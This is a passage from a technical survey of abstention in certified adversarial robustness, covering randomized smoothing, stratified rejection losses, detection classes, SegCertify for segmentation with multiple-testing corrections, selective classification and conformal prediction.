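Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that a two-class classifier faces a trade-off between accuracy and robustness whichever region it abstains on. They keep the decision boundary fixed and enlarge the abstention region. Natural error, which they call nominal error, rises by the probability that a clean input falls in the added part and would have been classified correctly. Adversarial error falls by the probability that a perturbed input falls there and would have been misclassified.

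For an input that is a single number, they also show that moving any edge of the best region outward must reduce adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error. Otherwise, extending the region at one edge and shrinking it at another could improve it.

Al Makdah and colleagues conclude that abstaining can improve robustness only at the expense of nominal performance. This conclusion depends on their keeping the boundary fixed and counting an abstention on a clean input as equal to a mistake. Retraining, which moves the boundary, can sometimes improve both errors, as CARL did compared with the baseline. And because they count abstentions as mistakes, abstaining on a clean input that the classifier would have misclassified doesn't reduce the measured error. In Laidlaw and Feizi's results, the band of 4/255 reduced wrong answers on clean images from 22.9% to 7.0%, which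 a user who prefers abstentions to mistakes would count as an improvement.

### Charging for abstentions on small perturbations

Robust error with rejection doesn't count abstaining on a perturbed input as an error, even if the perturbation is too small to matter. Chen and colleagues found an extreme example in CCAT, an existing method that trains a network to have low confidence on perturbed images and abstains when confidence is low. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, CCAT abstained on only 1.82% of clean images and had a robust accuracy of 75.50% when abstentions under attack didn't count as errors. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a change of at most 0.02 per pixel was enough to make CCAT abstain on 99.30% of the images.

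Their solution, which they call stratified rejection, makes the loss for an abstention depend on the size d of the perturbation. A step loss is 1 for abstentions on perturbations up to some fraction of the attacker's budget r, and 0 for larger ones. A ramp loss is (1 − d/r)^t, which falls smoothly from 1 on the clean input to 0 at the full budget. Predicting a wrong class always gives a loss of 1. The total robust loss is the average, over test inputs, of the largest loss an attacker can cause.

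To apply this loss to the example with σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, let the budget be r = R = 0.58 and the ramp be a straight line (t = 1). With 100 votes, the attacker's best perturbation has size about 0.50. It makes PREDICT abstain about 78% of the time, and each abstention adds a loss of 0.14, so the expected loss is about 0.11. With 10,000 votes, the expected loss falls to about 0.01, because only perturbations close to the full budget still cause abstentions.

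A user may not know the right penalty for abstaining in advance, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve. For each share u between 0 and 1, they count an input as an error if an attacker can cause a wrong class within r or an abstention within u · r. At u = 0 this is robust error with rejection, and at u = 1 it is ordinary robust error, with every abstention counted as a mistake. For any penalty that decreases from 1 to 0 as the perturbation grows, the total robust loss is a weighted average of this curve.

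They also proved a bound on the curve for two classes. Any classifier can be given a band of width s in which it abstains. The new classifier's error at u is then at most the original classifier's robust error at the larger of u · r + s and r − s. The geometry is the same as for the smoothed classifier. If every input is at least 0.75r from the boundary, a classifier with a band of width 0.25r gives correct answers out to 0.5r and no wrong answers out to r. Chen and colleagues show that no method can improve on the bound for every dataset.

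Their own method, CPR, is close to Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline. CPR attacks each input within a small radius and abstains if the predicted class changes. They tested it against attacks designed for it, some to force abstentions and others to cause confident mistakes. The table gives total robust loss on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255.

| Method | Only clean abstentions cost | Step loss, first 5% of budget | Ramp loss, t = 2 |
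|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, abstaining at low confidence | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| Training with a detection class | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

CCAT's loss rises to its maximum once small perturbations count toward it. CPR has the lowest loss in every column, but on MNIST, with the same ramp loss and changes of up to 0.3, its loss was 0.130, compared with 0.075 for the best method that abstains at low confidence. CPR abstained on many large perturbations that the other method could classify correctly. All these values come from attacks, so they are lower bounds on the true loss.

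### Networks with a provable detection class

The method in the third row of the table comes from *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection* (Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter, 2021). It adds an extra output, the detection class, to a network and trains the network so that a proof can cover both correct answers and abstentions. Unlike randomized smoothing, the method uses no noise or votes, and its guarantee holds with certainty instead of with probability at least 1 − α. However, it requires access to the network's internal calculations.

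The proof uses interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of values that each pixel can take under attack and calculates a range for every number in the next layer, then repeats this through the network. For an ordinary network, the proof succeeds if the true class's score exceeds every other score throughout the final ranges. With a detection class a, it is enough that

max(score of y, score of a) ≥ score of k

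for every wrong class k and every combination of scores that the attacker can produce. The network then returns either y or an abstention.

The maximum makes this condition hard to check directly, but the larger of two scores is never less than a weighted average of them. For fixed weights, the lowest value of this average minus the score of k is easy to find once the ranges for the last hidden layer are known. If this value is at least zero for some choice of weights, the condition holds. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2022) describes this method and extends it to several detection classes.

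On CIFAR-10, Sheikholeslami and colleagues proved a robust error below 63.63% for changes of up to 8/255 and below 67.92% for changes of up to 16/255. The corresponding natural errors, measured on clean images, were 55.6% and 66.37%. Baharlouei and colleagues report that interval training without a detection class had a natural error of 50.51% and a robust error of 65.23% at 8/255. The detection class thus reduced robust error by 1.6 points but increased natural error by 5.1. Baharlouei and colleagues label the robust errors in their comparison as attack success rates, but they list the same 63.63% that the earlier paper reports as a proved bound, so the figures may not all measure the same thing.

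Baharlouei and colleagues found that adding detection classes to shallow CIFAR-10 networks improved performance up to four classes, after which it declined. Performance was worse with ten classes than with one because most perturbed images went to the same few detection classes. A penalty for leaving classes unused corrected this. For a deeper network at 8/255, their method lowered the attack's success rate to 60.29%, with a natural error of 56.44%.

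### When abstention is the attacker's goal

Whether a forced abstention is harmless depends on what happens after it. Chen and colleagues answer the self-driving example with a car that abstains on a slightly altered speed-limit sign. The car may be unable to choose a response, so a human has to intervene. An attacker who wanted to disrupt traffic would then have succeeded without causing a misclassification.

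Some theoretical benefits of abstaining disappear if abstentions are penalized. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can change a network's internal features by any amount, but only in a random direction. It proves that every classifier that must answer has at least one class for which this attacker succeeds nearly half the time. This is because at least one class occupies no more than half of any large ball in feature space, so a long enough random move leaves that class about half the time.

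Their remedy is to find the nearest training example and abstain if it is farther away than a fixed distance. To cause a mistake, the attacker must land close to an example of another class, and in a space with many dimensions, a random direction almost never leads there. The classifier is therefore robust if abstentions are not penalized. But the attacker can always force an abstention by moving the features far from all training examples.

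*Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) studies attackers who force abstention by tampering with a model's training so that a trigger, such as a pattern added to an image, makes certification fail. In the experiments, the trigger caused abstention in almost all cases. The paper concludes that any fallback used after an abstention must be able to handle the system's full load, since abstention rates on ordinary data are a poor guide to the rate under attack. It also calls for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force abstention.

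R_τ provides such a guarantee for small perturbations at prediction time. For the CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 and 100 votes, it covers at least 25% of the images against perturbations of up to 0.58. An operator who relies only on this guarantee would have to plan for abstentions on up to three quarters of attacked images, plus 3% of the rest. The guarantee holds even if someone has tampered with the base classifier, because the proof makes no assumptions about f. But a visible trigger would usually be too large for the guarantee to cover, since turning even one black pixel white is a perturbation of size 1.

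In a safety filter, the refusal itself can need protection. Delattre, Wu and colleagues certify filters that flag unsafe combinations of text and images. Their smoothed filter flags an input if the base filter does so with probability above τ under noise, and they set τ well below ½ so that an attacker cannot easily remove a flag. Suppose the attacker changes only the image, with σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.1. An unsafe image that the base filter flags 99% of the time under noise is guaranteed to keep its flag out to a distance of 0.90, compared with 0.58 at τ = ½. But a harmless image that it flags 1% of the time is guaranteed to stay unflagged only out to 0.26, down from 0.58 at τ = ½. Lowering the threshold therefore makes it harder for an attacker to get unsafe material through, but easier to get harmless material blocked.

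## Testing many outputs at once in image segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. Smoothing the model takes a separate vote for each pixel, so one image can require millions of tests. Images in Cityscapes, a standard collection of street scenes, have 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, or 2,097,152.

If we run CERTIFY on every pixel to get one certificate for the whole image, the image's radius is the smallest of the pixels' radii, and a single abstention leaves the image without a certificate. Near-ties are hard to avoid where two objects meet, because noise shifts the boundary the model draws between them. Treating the complete labeling as one class does not help. If each pixel independently kept its usual label in 99.9999% of noisy copies, all the pixels would keep their usual labels in only 12% of copies.

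If each pixel instead gets its own certificate at α = 0.001, a Cityscapes image, which has 2,097,152 pixels, can have up to 2,097,152 × 0.001, or about 2,100, false certificates on average. The average is that high only if every pixel's probability is exactly at the threshold being tested. But even if only 1% of the pixels are at the threshold, about 21 certificates per image are false on average.

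### A threshold for every pixel

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, solve both problems with a procedure called SegCertify. They build abstention into the definition of the smoothed model. For a threshold τ of at least ½, the model gives a pixel its top class if that class has probability above τ under the noise, and abstains on the pixel otherwise. Every labeled pixel then has a certified radius of at least

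R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ).

With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius R is about 0.17. It limits the perturbation of the whole image, not of each pixel. An attacker could use up the entire radius by changing one color value of one pixel by 43 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

SegCertify estimates this model as follows:

1. Run the base model on n0 noisy copies of the image. The most frequent label at each pixel becomes that pixel's candidate.
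2. Run it on n fresh copies and count the votes for each candidate. All pixels share these copies, so the image needs n runs, not n runs per pixel.
3. For each pixel, compute the p-value P(X ≥ k), where k is the candidate's vote count and X ~ Binomial(n, τ). The null hypothesis is that the candidate's probability is at most τ.
4. Apply a correction for the number of tests, label the pixels that pass, and abstain on the rest.

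A near-tied pixel now loses only its own label. Fischer and colleagues simulated 100 outputs, one of which was five times as error-prone as the others. That output could make the single-certificate approach fail completely, while SegCertify with 1,000 votes still certified nearly all the others.

The paper states that the thresholded model gives a labeled pixel the same output everywhere within R, but the proof shows only that the pixel's top class stays the same. As with the abstention bands in the previous section, a tiny perturbation may make the model abstain on the pixel, but no perturbation smaller than 2R can make it return a different label.

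### Bonferroni and Holm

The correction in step 4 keeps the probability of even one false certificate in the image at or below α. The Bonferroni correction compares each of the N p-values with α/N, so each test has at most an α/N probability of giving a false certificate. The probability that at least one test does so is at most the sum of these N probabilities, which is at most α. This holds even if the tests are not independent, which matters here because all pixels share the same noise.

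The Holm correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with α/N, α/(N − 1), and so on up to α. It stops at the first p-value above its limit and abstains on that pixel and all later ones. The table shows five pixels with n = 100, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001.

| Votes for the candidate | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 0.0000001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
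| 91 | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | 0.00025 |
| 90 | 0.00014 | 0.0002 | 0.00033 |
| 89 | 0.00039 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 60 | above 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

Bonferroni certifies three pixels and Holm certifies four. The pixel with 60 votes fails either way and does not affect the others.

Holm's larger limits still keep the probability of wrongly certifying any pixel at or below α. Suppose that m of the N pixels should not be certified. With probability at least 1 − α, all of their p-values are above α/m. In that case, when the procedure reaches the first of these pixels, at least m pixels remain to be tested, so the limit is at most α/m and the procedure stops without certifying any of the m.

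Correcting for two million tests makes certification only modestly harder. With n = 100 and τ = 0.75, a pixel tested alone needs 89 votes, and a pixel in a Cityscapes image needs 98 under Bonferroni. If Holm has already certified 90% of the image, its p-value limit is ten times higher than Bonferroni's, and 97 votes are enough. In most of the experiments by Fischer and colleagues, switching from Holm to Bonferroni raised the share of abstained pixels by at most 0.3 percentage points, because few pixels were close to the threshold. The largest increase was 1.7 points.

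SegCertify can also tolerate a small number of errors. If the user accepts false certificates on up to 1% of the pixels and wants the probability of exceeding that share to be at most α, SegCertify can compare each p-value with α/100, whatever the image size. The required count then falls from 98 to 93.

### How τ and n trade off

A higher τ gives a larger radius but makes more pixels abstain, and it also requires more votes. Even a unanimous vote has a p-value of τⁿ, so no pixel can pass unless

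n ≥ ln(N/α) / ln(1/τ).

For a Cityscapes image at α = 0.001, this minimum is 75 votes at τ = 0.75 and 419 at τ = 0.95. The next table gives the fewest votes that pass under Bonferroni.

| τ | R at σ = 0.25 | Needed out of 100 | Needed out of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 98 | 432 |
| 0.95 | 0.41 | impossible | 499 |

At τ = 0.75, a pixel's top class needs almost all of the votes when there are 100, but only about 86% when there are 500. Fischer and colleagues found that with 300 votes on Cityscapes, certified accuracy declined slowly up to τ = 0.92 and then dropped abruptly. This is close to the highest possible τ for 300 votes, which the formula puts at 0.93.

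### The first results

In 2021, Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 images from Cityscapes, which has 19 classes, and 100 from Pascal Context, which is more varied and has 59. They trained the base models at σ = 0.25 and used n0 = 10, n = 100, τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001. "Half size" means the model shrinks each noisy image before labeling it and then enlarges the result.

| Image size and σ | R | Correct, Cityscapes | Abstained, Cityscapes | Correct, Pascal | Abstained, Pascal |
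|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 11% | 55% | 22% |
| Full, 0.33 | 0.22 | 78% | 20% | 46% | 34% |
| Full, 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 40% | 17% | 41% |
| Half, 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 6% | 48% | 9% |
| Half, 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 10% | 36% | 21% |

Without smoothing, the full-size base models labeled 91% and 53% of pixels correctly. Certification therefore reduced accuracy only slightly at σ = 0.25, and the researchers conclude that most abstentions fell on pixels that the base model got wrong or that belonged to classes left out of the evaluation. At σ = 0.5, shrinking the image raised accuracy on Cityscapes from 34% to 86%, because averaging neighboring pixels removes much of the noise.

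Raising τ to 0.95 and n to 500 at σ = 0.25 increased the radius from 0.17 to 0.41. On quarter-size images, this raised abstention from 7% to 11% on Cityscapes and from 13% to 30% on Pascal Context. The time per Cityscapes image rose from 70 to 229 seconds.

SegCertify did less well on 3D shapes made of 2,048 points, where the model assigns each point to a part such as a chair leg. With 1,000 votes and τ = 0.75, it labeled 62% of the points correctly and abstained on 32%, while the base model labeled 81% correctly. Noise can move a point onto a different part, which changes its correct label.

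### Results since 2025

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, repeated the Cityscapes test on 1,024 by 1,024 pixel images, counting abstentions as errors. At σ = 0.2, SegCertify certified 83.1% of pixels correctly at radius 0.1 with 80 runs per image, and 84.8% at radius 0.17 with 120 runs. With 60 runs, the best result at radius 0.17 was 38.9%, at σ = 0.4. The minimum-vote formula explains most of this drop. Reaching radius 0.17 at a lower σ requires a higher τ, and 60 unanimous votes are too few for any of the lower noise levels they tried.

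They also trained a network whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the input. This network uses no votes and never abstains, and its guarantee holds with certainty. It certified 81.8% of pixels at radius 0.1 and 77.3% at 0.17, in about 0.1 seconds per image instead of 60. Only the faster method is usable in a car that has to react within a second. When the researchers applied both methods to the same network on a smaller dataset, SegCertify gave the better certificate only with more than 1,000 votes.

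SegCertify treats each pixel as if an attacker could devote the whole perturbation to it, but one perturbation has to change all the targeted pixels at once. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses this fact to prove stronger limits on how many pixels can change. Its method adds less noise near the pixels being labeled and more farther away, so attacks on different regions have to share the same perturbation budget. Massena and colleagues cite figures of 153,600 noisy runs and 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image for this method.

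*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) presents another alternative to smoothing. The method estimates which labels each pixel could receive under perturbation and marks a pixel as "unknown" if more than one is possible, so it too leaves some pixels undecided.

### Fewer abstentions through coarser labels

A pixel whose votes are split between "car" and "truck" is almost certainly a vehicle. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) extends SegCertify to return the broader label in such cases. Its procedure, AdaptiveCertify, uses the selection sample to measure the gap between the average scores of a pixel's two leading classes, and tests a broader label when the gap is smaller. In the fresh sample, a vote for any class within the broader label counts toward that label, which can only lower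 the p-value.

The table gives the share of abstained pixels at σ = 0.25, n = 100 and τ = 0.75. ACDC contains street scenes in bad weather or at night, and COCO-Stuff has 171 classes.

| Dataset | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| ACDC | 21.8% | 16.4% |
| Pascal Context | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| COCO-Stuff | 21.7% | 14.2% |

On Cityscapes, SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of the pixels at object boundaries and on 5.1% of the others. AdaptiveCertify lowered these shares to 13.7% and 3.7%.

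Broader labels are less informative, and labeling everything "object" would eliminate abstention. The researchers therefore score a correct label that covers G of K classes as 1 − ln G / ln K, so a label covering four of the 19 Cityscapes classes scores 0.53. The average score rose only from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff. Broad labels are mostly valuable when it is enough to know, for example, that something ahead is a vehicle.

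### Fewer abstentions through shaped noise

Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, change the noise instead of the labels. For each image, they find the 500 most similar training images and add noise only in the directions in which those images differ. In face photographs, this changes features such as the mouth or skin tone instead of adding grain. They ran SegCertify with both kinds of noise on CelebAMask-HQ, a set of face photographs with labeled parts, using 100 votes and τ = 0.75.

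| σ | Abstained, ordinary noise | Abstained, shaped noise | Correct, ordinary noise | Correct, shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6% | 2.5% | 90.5% | 94.0% |
| 0.50 | 40.1% | 13.8% | 26.9% | 84.3% |
| 1.00 | 8.8% | 30.6% | 27.0% | 67.8% |

In the last row, ordinary noise leads to fewer abstentions but much lower accuracy, because it hides the face so completely that the model assigns nearly the same labels to every noisy copy.

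The comparison favors shaped noise in two ways. The segmentation model had not been retrained on noisy images, which hurts it most under ordinary noise. The same σ also produces different amounts of noise, because the shaped noise is scaled to the differences among similar images. The certificates protect against different changes as well, since the certified region for shaped noise extends only in the directions in which the similar images vary and does not cover an attacker who alters pixels in other ways.

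### Certified explanations

An attribution method explains a classifier's prediction by scoring how much each pixel contributed to it. Small perturbations to the image can change these scores greatly without changing the prediction. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) turns attribution into a two-class segmentation problem. In each noisy copy of the image, the K% of pixels with the highest scores are labeled "important" and the rest "unimportant". SegCertify then certifies each pixel as important or unimportant, or abstains.

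The experiments covered 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, with 100 votes, σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which gives a radius of 0.10. The best overall results came from RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records how the answer changes, and LRP, which traces the output score back through the network layer by layer. The other methods that work backward through the network had almost no certified pixels when applied directly to the input.

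A stable explanation can still be wrong. The researchers arranged four images in a grid and checked whether the pixels certified as important fell in the image that showed the class in question. Two gradient-based methods, applied to the network's last spatial layer, had very high certification rates but did no better than chance. Both methods produced nearly the same grid pattern for every input.

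The same approach can certify which parts of a network are responsible for a behavior. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) start with a method that uses example images to find the parts a network uses to recognize a class. They run it on many random subsets of the examples and certify each part as included or excluded, or abstain on it. In their main image experiments, the certificate covers any change to a single example. For 3,840 parts, the Bonferroni correction only about doubled the minimum number of runs, because that minimum grows with the logarithm of the number of tests.

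Leaving out the abstained parts reduced the share of the network kept for ImageNet classes from 70% to 34% and raised accuracy from 83% to 95%. However, the researchers tested each reduced network only on images of its own class, so a network that always answered with that class would score 100%. The accuracy gain may therefore partly reflect a bias toward that class, though this doesn't affect the reduction in size.

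## Abstention from too few samples and abstention from doubt

PREDICT, CERTIFY and SegCertify abstain when the votes are insufficient to determine the smoothed classifier's answer. Selective classification, an older line of research, studies classifiers that abstain when their answer is likely to be wrong. The two kinds of abstention often occur on the same inputs, but their causes and guarantees differ.

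A selective classifier is a model paired with a rule that decides, for each input, whether to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those inputs:

selective risk = P(answers and is wrong) / P(answers).

A stricter rule lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if the inputs it rejects are mostly ones the model would get wrong.

### Chow's rule

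Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for someone who knows the true probability of every label given the input. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and an abstention costs t. If the most likely label has probability m, answering with it costs 1 − m on average. Answering is therefore cheaper than abstaining when

m > 1 − t.

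With t = 0.1, the classifier should answer only if the most likely label has a probability above 0.9. With two classes, that probability is never below ½, so the classifier should never abstain if t is ½ or more.

*What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives a rule for when a two-class classifier should abstain if its mistakes carry different penalties. Suppose the penalty is 10 for missing an illness, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for referring the patient to a specialist. The classifier should then answer "healthy" if the probability of illness is below 5%, answer "ill" if it is above 50%, and refer the patient if it is in between.

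Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the abstention rate alone. Suppose raising t from 0.10 to 0.11 makes the classifier answer another 2% of inputs. On these inputs m lies between 0.89 and 0.90, so between 10% and 11% of the new answers are wrong, which adds about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate. Adding up these increases from t = 0 gives the total error rate without labeled data.

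All of this requires the true probabilities. The usual approach, which *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* calls the plug-in rule, is to use estimates instead. But *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid the need for true probabilities. Their method requires only a confidence score that ranks the inputs, plus labeled examples that played no part in training. The user chooses a target risk r* and a failure probability δ, and the method searches for the lowest threshold on the score that keeps selective risk below r*:

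1. Sort the examples by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the examples at or above the threshold and the model's mistakes on them.
3. Compute an upper bound on the selective risk from these counts.
4. If the bound is below r*, try a lower threshold. Otherwise, try a higher one. Keep halving the remaining range until the search ends.

Step 3 uses the upper Clopper–Pearson bound, while CERTIFY uses the lower one. For k mistakes on M answered examples, the upper bound is the error rate b at which P(X ≤ k) equals the chosen level, where X ~ Binomial(M, b). For 240 mistakes on 3,000 examples, the observed rate is 8% and the bound at level 0.001 is about 9.6%. The search divides δ equally among its rounds, which gives 15 shares for 25,000 examples.

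The proof treats each threshold as fixed, but the search uses the labels to choose it. To correct this, the user can set a list of thresholds in advance, test them from the strictest to the most lenient, each at the full level δ, and stop at the first failure. The last threshold that passed can be too lenient only if the first unsafe one on the list passed its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

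The table shows results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet with δ = 0.001. The confidence score was the network's highest output probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv used about 25,000 images to set the threshold and the same number to test it.

| Target risk | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25.9% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 48.8% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 65.0% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 19.6% |
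| 25% | 96.1% | 24.5% |

A poor score reduces coverage but does not invalidate the bound. With another network at 60% coverage, using the highest output probability as the score gave an error rate of 10%, while a score based on repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off gave more than 20%.

### Doubt about the vote and doubt about the label

PREDICT tests whether the votes identify g(x), without using the true label. It abstains because it has too few votes, so its abstentions disappear as n grows unless the top two classes are exactly tied. A selective classifier abstains because the label is in doubt, and more votes do not remove that doubt.

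Suppose that for some input the top two classes have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45, and g is wrong on 40% of similar inputs. PREDICT abstains in 99% of runs with 100 votes and almost never with 10,000. Chow's rule with t = 0.1 abstains in both cases, because the error probability of 0.4 is higher than 0.1.

The two kinds of abstention overlap because, with two classes, PREDICT abstains when the winner's share of the votes is below a threshold. The threshold is 67% for 100 votes, about 55% for 1,000 and about 52% for 10,000. Since more votes lower the threshold, they should raise both coverage and selective risk. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show this pattern.

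| Votes | Coverage | Accuracy among answered | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 74% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 71% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 70% | 30% |

Using 100 votes instead of 10,000 removed PREDICT's answers on 11% of the images, and about 64% of those answers were wrong. If PREDICT had abstained on random images instead, about 30% of the removed answers would have been wrong. When Geifman and El-Yaniv tightened their threshold from 96.1% coverage to 86.8%, about 70% of the answers they removed were wrong, so PREDICT filtered out mistakes almost as efficiently as a rule designed to do so. The comparison is rough because Cohen and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 on noisy images and rounded their figures to whole percentages.

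### Why the overlap is not a guarantee

A near-tie means that noise easily changes f's answer. This tends to happen on images that are hard to classify, but the test does not guarantee it. PREDICT never abstains for a classifier that always returns the same class, however often that class is wrong. LLaMA3 likewise never abstained in Li's test on an unfamiliar dataset, although it did no better than chance.

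With many classes, PREDICT can also return a class when the votes suggest doubt, as in the earlier example where the top two classes received 31 and 9 of the 100 votes.

α also does not limit the selective risk, because it covers only sampling errors. For any fixed α, taking more votes moves the selective risk toward the error rate of the smoothed classifier g, which was about 30% on ImageNet.

### One threshold, two guarantees

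The method of Geifman and El-Yaniv works with any confidence score, so the winner's vote share, which estimates p_A, can serve as one. A user who wants both kinds of guarantee can proceed as follows:

1. Fix n, α and a list of thresholds θ.
2. For each labeled example, draw n votes and run PREDICT. Record whether it returned a class, the winner's vote share, and whether the winner matches the label.
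3. For each θ, count an example as answered if PREDICT returned a class and the vote share was at least θ. Test the thresholds from the strictest to the most lenient, and keep the last one that passes.
4. Apply the same procedure to new inputs, with the same n and α.

The threshold only removes answers, so each call still returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α. With probability at least 1 − δ, the selective risk is also at most r*. The bound on selective risk includes mistakes caused by unlucky votes, because the labeled examples went through the same noisy procedure. It would not hold if the user set the threshold with 10,000 votes per example and then predicted with 100, since vote shares vary much more with 100.

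For any one new input, the probability that the calibration failed or that the votes return a class other than g(x) is at most δ + α. The δ term applies once, when the user sets the threshold, and the α term applies separately to each call.

Certified radii apply to g, so someone who relies on them may also want to know how often g itself is wrong on the answered inputs. That error rate is at most the selective risk plus α/coverage. If the procedure answers 3,000 of 5,000 examples and the bound on selective risk is 9.6%, the bound on g's error rate is about 9.8%.

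With few votes, the guarantee still holds but coverage falls. For an input with p_A = 0.8, the share of 100 votes that go to class A has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Ranking inputs by this share is therefore noisy, and more of them must be rejected to reach the same risk. More votes improve the ranking only until it matches the ranking by p_A.

The user can also apply the threshold to CERTIFY's lower bound L. Requiring L to be at least 0.8 guarantees a certified radius of at least 0.84σ.

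The selective risk is an average over inputs similar to the labeled examples, so the error rate among answers for a rare class could be much higher.

### What fails under attack

PREDICT's own guarantee still holds under attack. With probability at least 1 − α, PREDICT either returns g(x′) at a perturbed input x′ or abstains. But the bound on selective risk fails, because the labeled examples no longer represent the inputs the classifier receives.

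Suppose σ = 0.25, θ = 0.8, and a wrong class has probability 0.3 on a clean input. The rule would rarely return any class for that input, because no class has probability above 0.7. In the worst case, a perturbation of length 0.5 raises the wrong class's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.3) + 2), or about 0.93, and the rule returns that class.

An attacker can also raise selective risk without causing new mistakes, by forcing the classifier to abstain on inputs it gets right. If the classifier answers 60% of inputs and 8% of its answers are wrong, the wrong answers make up 4.8% of all inputs. An attacker who forced abstention on every correctly answered input could leave only those wrong answers, for a selective risk of 100%. Robust error with rejection does not have this problem because its denominator includes every input.

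The user can still use labeled examples to bound the share of all inputs on which an attacker can get a wrong class returned. An example counts as an error if any wrong class could reach a probability of θ within distance r. For θ = 0.8, σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, this includes every example on which a wrong class has a probability of at least 0.12. These probabilities are again estimated from votes, so the user needs upper confidence bounds for the wrong classes, and the rule must compare L with θ instead of the raw vote share.

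The decision whether to answer can also limit the certified radius. In ACES, the system that sends some inputs to an ordinary model, noisy votes decide which model answers, and this decision has its own certified radius. Horváth and colleagues take the smaller of the decision's radius and the answer's radius as the radius for the whole system. At high and low thresholds, nearly all noisy copies of most inputs led to the same decision, so the decision's radius was usually the largest that the number of votes allowed.

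### Returning a set of labels instead

Conformal prediction handles doubt by returning several labels instead of none. It guarantees that these labels include the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Researchers call this probability coverage, but we call it the inclusion rate to avoid confusion with the share of inputs answered.

The basic method also uses labeled examples. Suppose there are 100 examples and the target is 90%. The user scores how well each true label fits its input, for example by the network's output probability, and finds the highest threshold that at least 91 of the 100 scores reach. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score reaches the threshold. If the new input comes from the same source as the examples, its true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 101 scores, so it reaches the threshold with probability at least 91/101,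 just over 90%.

Painsky's sets contain the most likely class under the noise, while conformal sets contain the true label even when g is wrong.

The 90% is an average over all sets. If 40% of the sets contain only one class and a user acts only on those, up to a quarter of them could be wrong, because all the misses could be among them. Someone who needs a bound on the error rate of single answers should use a calibrated threshold instead.

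Adversarial attacks also break this guarantee. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Gendler and colleagues showed this in 2022 and proposed a fix based on randomized smoothing. Their method did not account for the error from using a finite number of votes. Yan and colleagues later found that correcting for this error made the prediction sets include every class.

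Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, reduce the problem to counting votes. Their method, BinCP, works as follows:

1. Fix a required vote share, such as 0.6. A noisy copy counts as a vote for a label if the label's score on that copy reaches a threshold τ.
2. Find the highest τ at which enough of the labeled examples give their true label at least 60% of the votes.
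3. To allow for perturbations up to length r, lower the required share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − r/σ).
4. For a new input, return every class that reaches the lowered share.

With σ = 0.25, the required share of votes falls to 0.23 for r = 0.25 and to 0.04 for r = 0.5. If the true label has at least 60% of the votes on the clean input, no perturbation up to length r can push its share below the lowered requirement, so the label stays in the set. One calculation covers all inputs and classes, whereas earlier methods needed at least one certificate for every calibration or test input.

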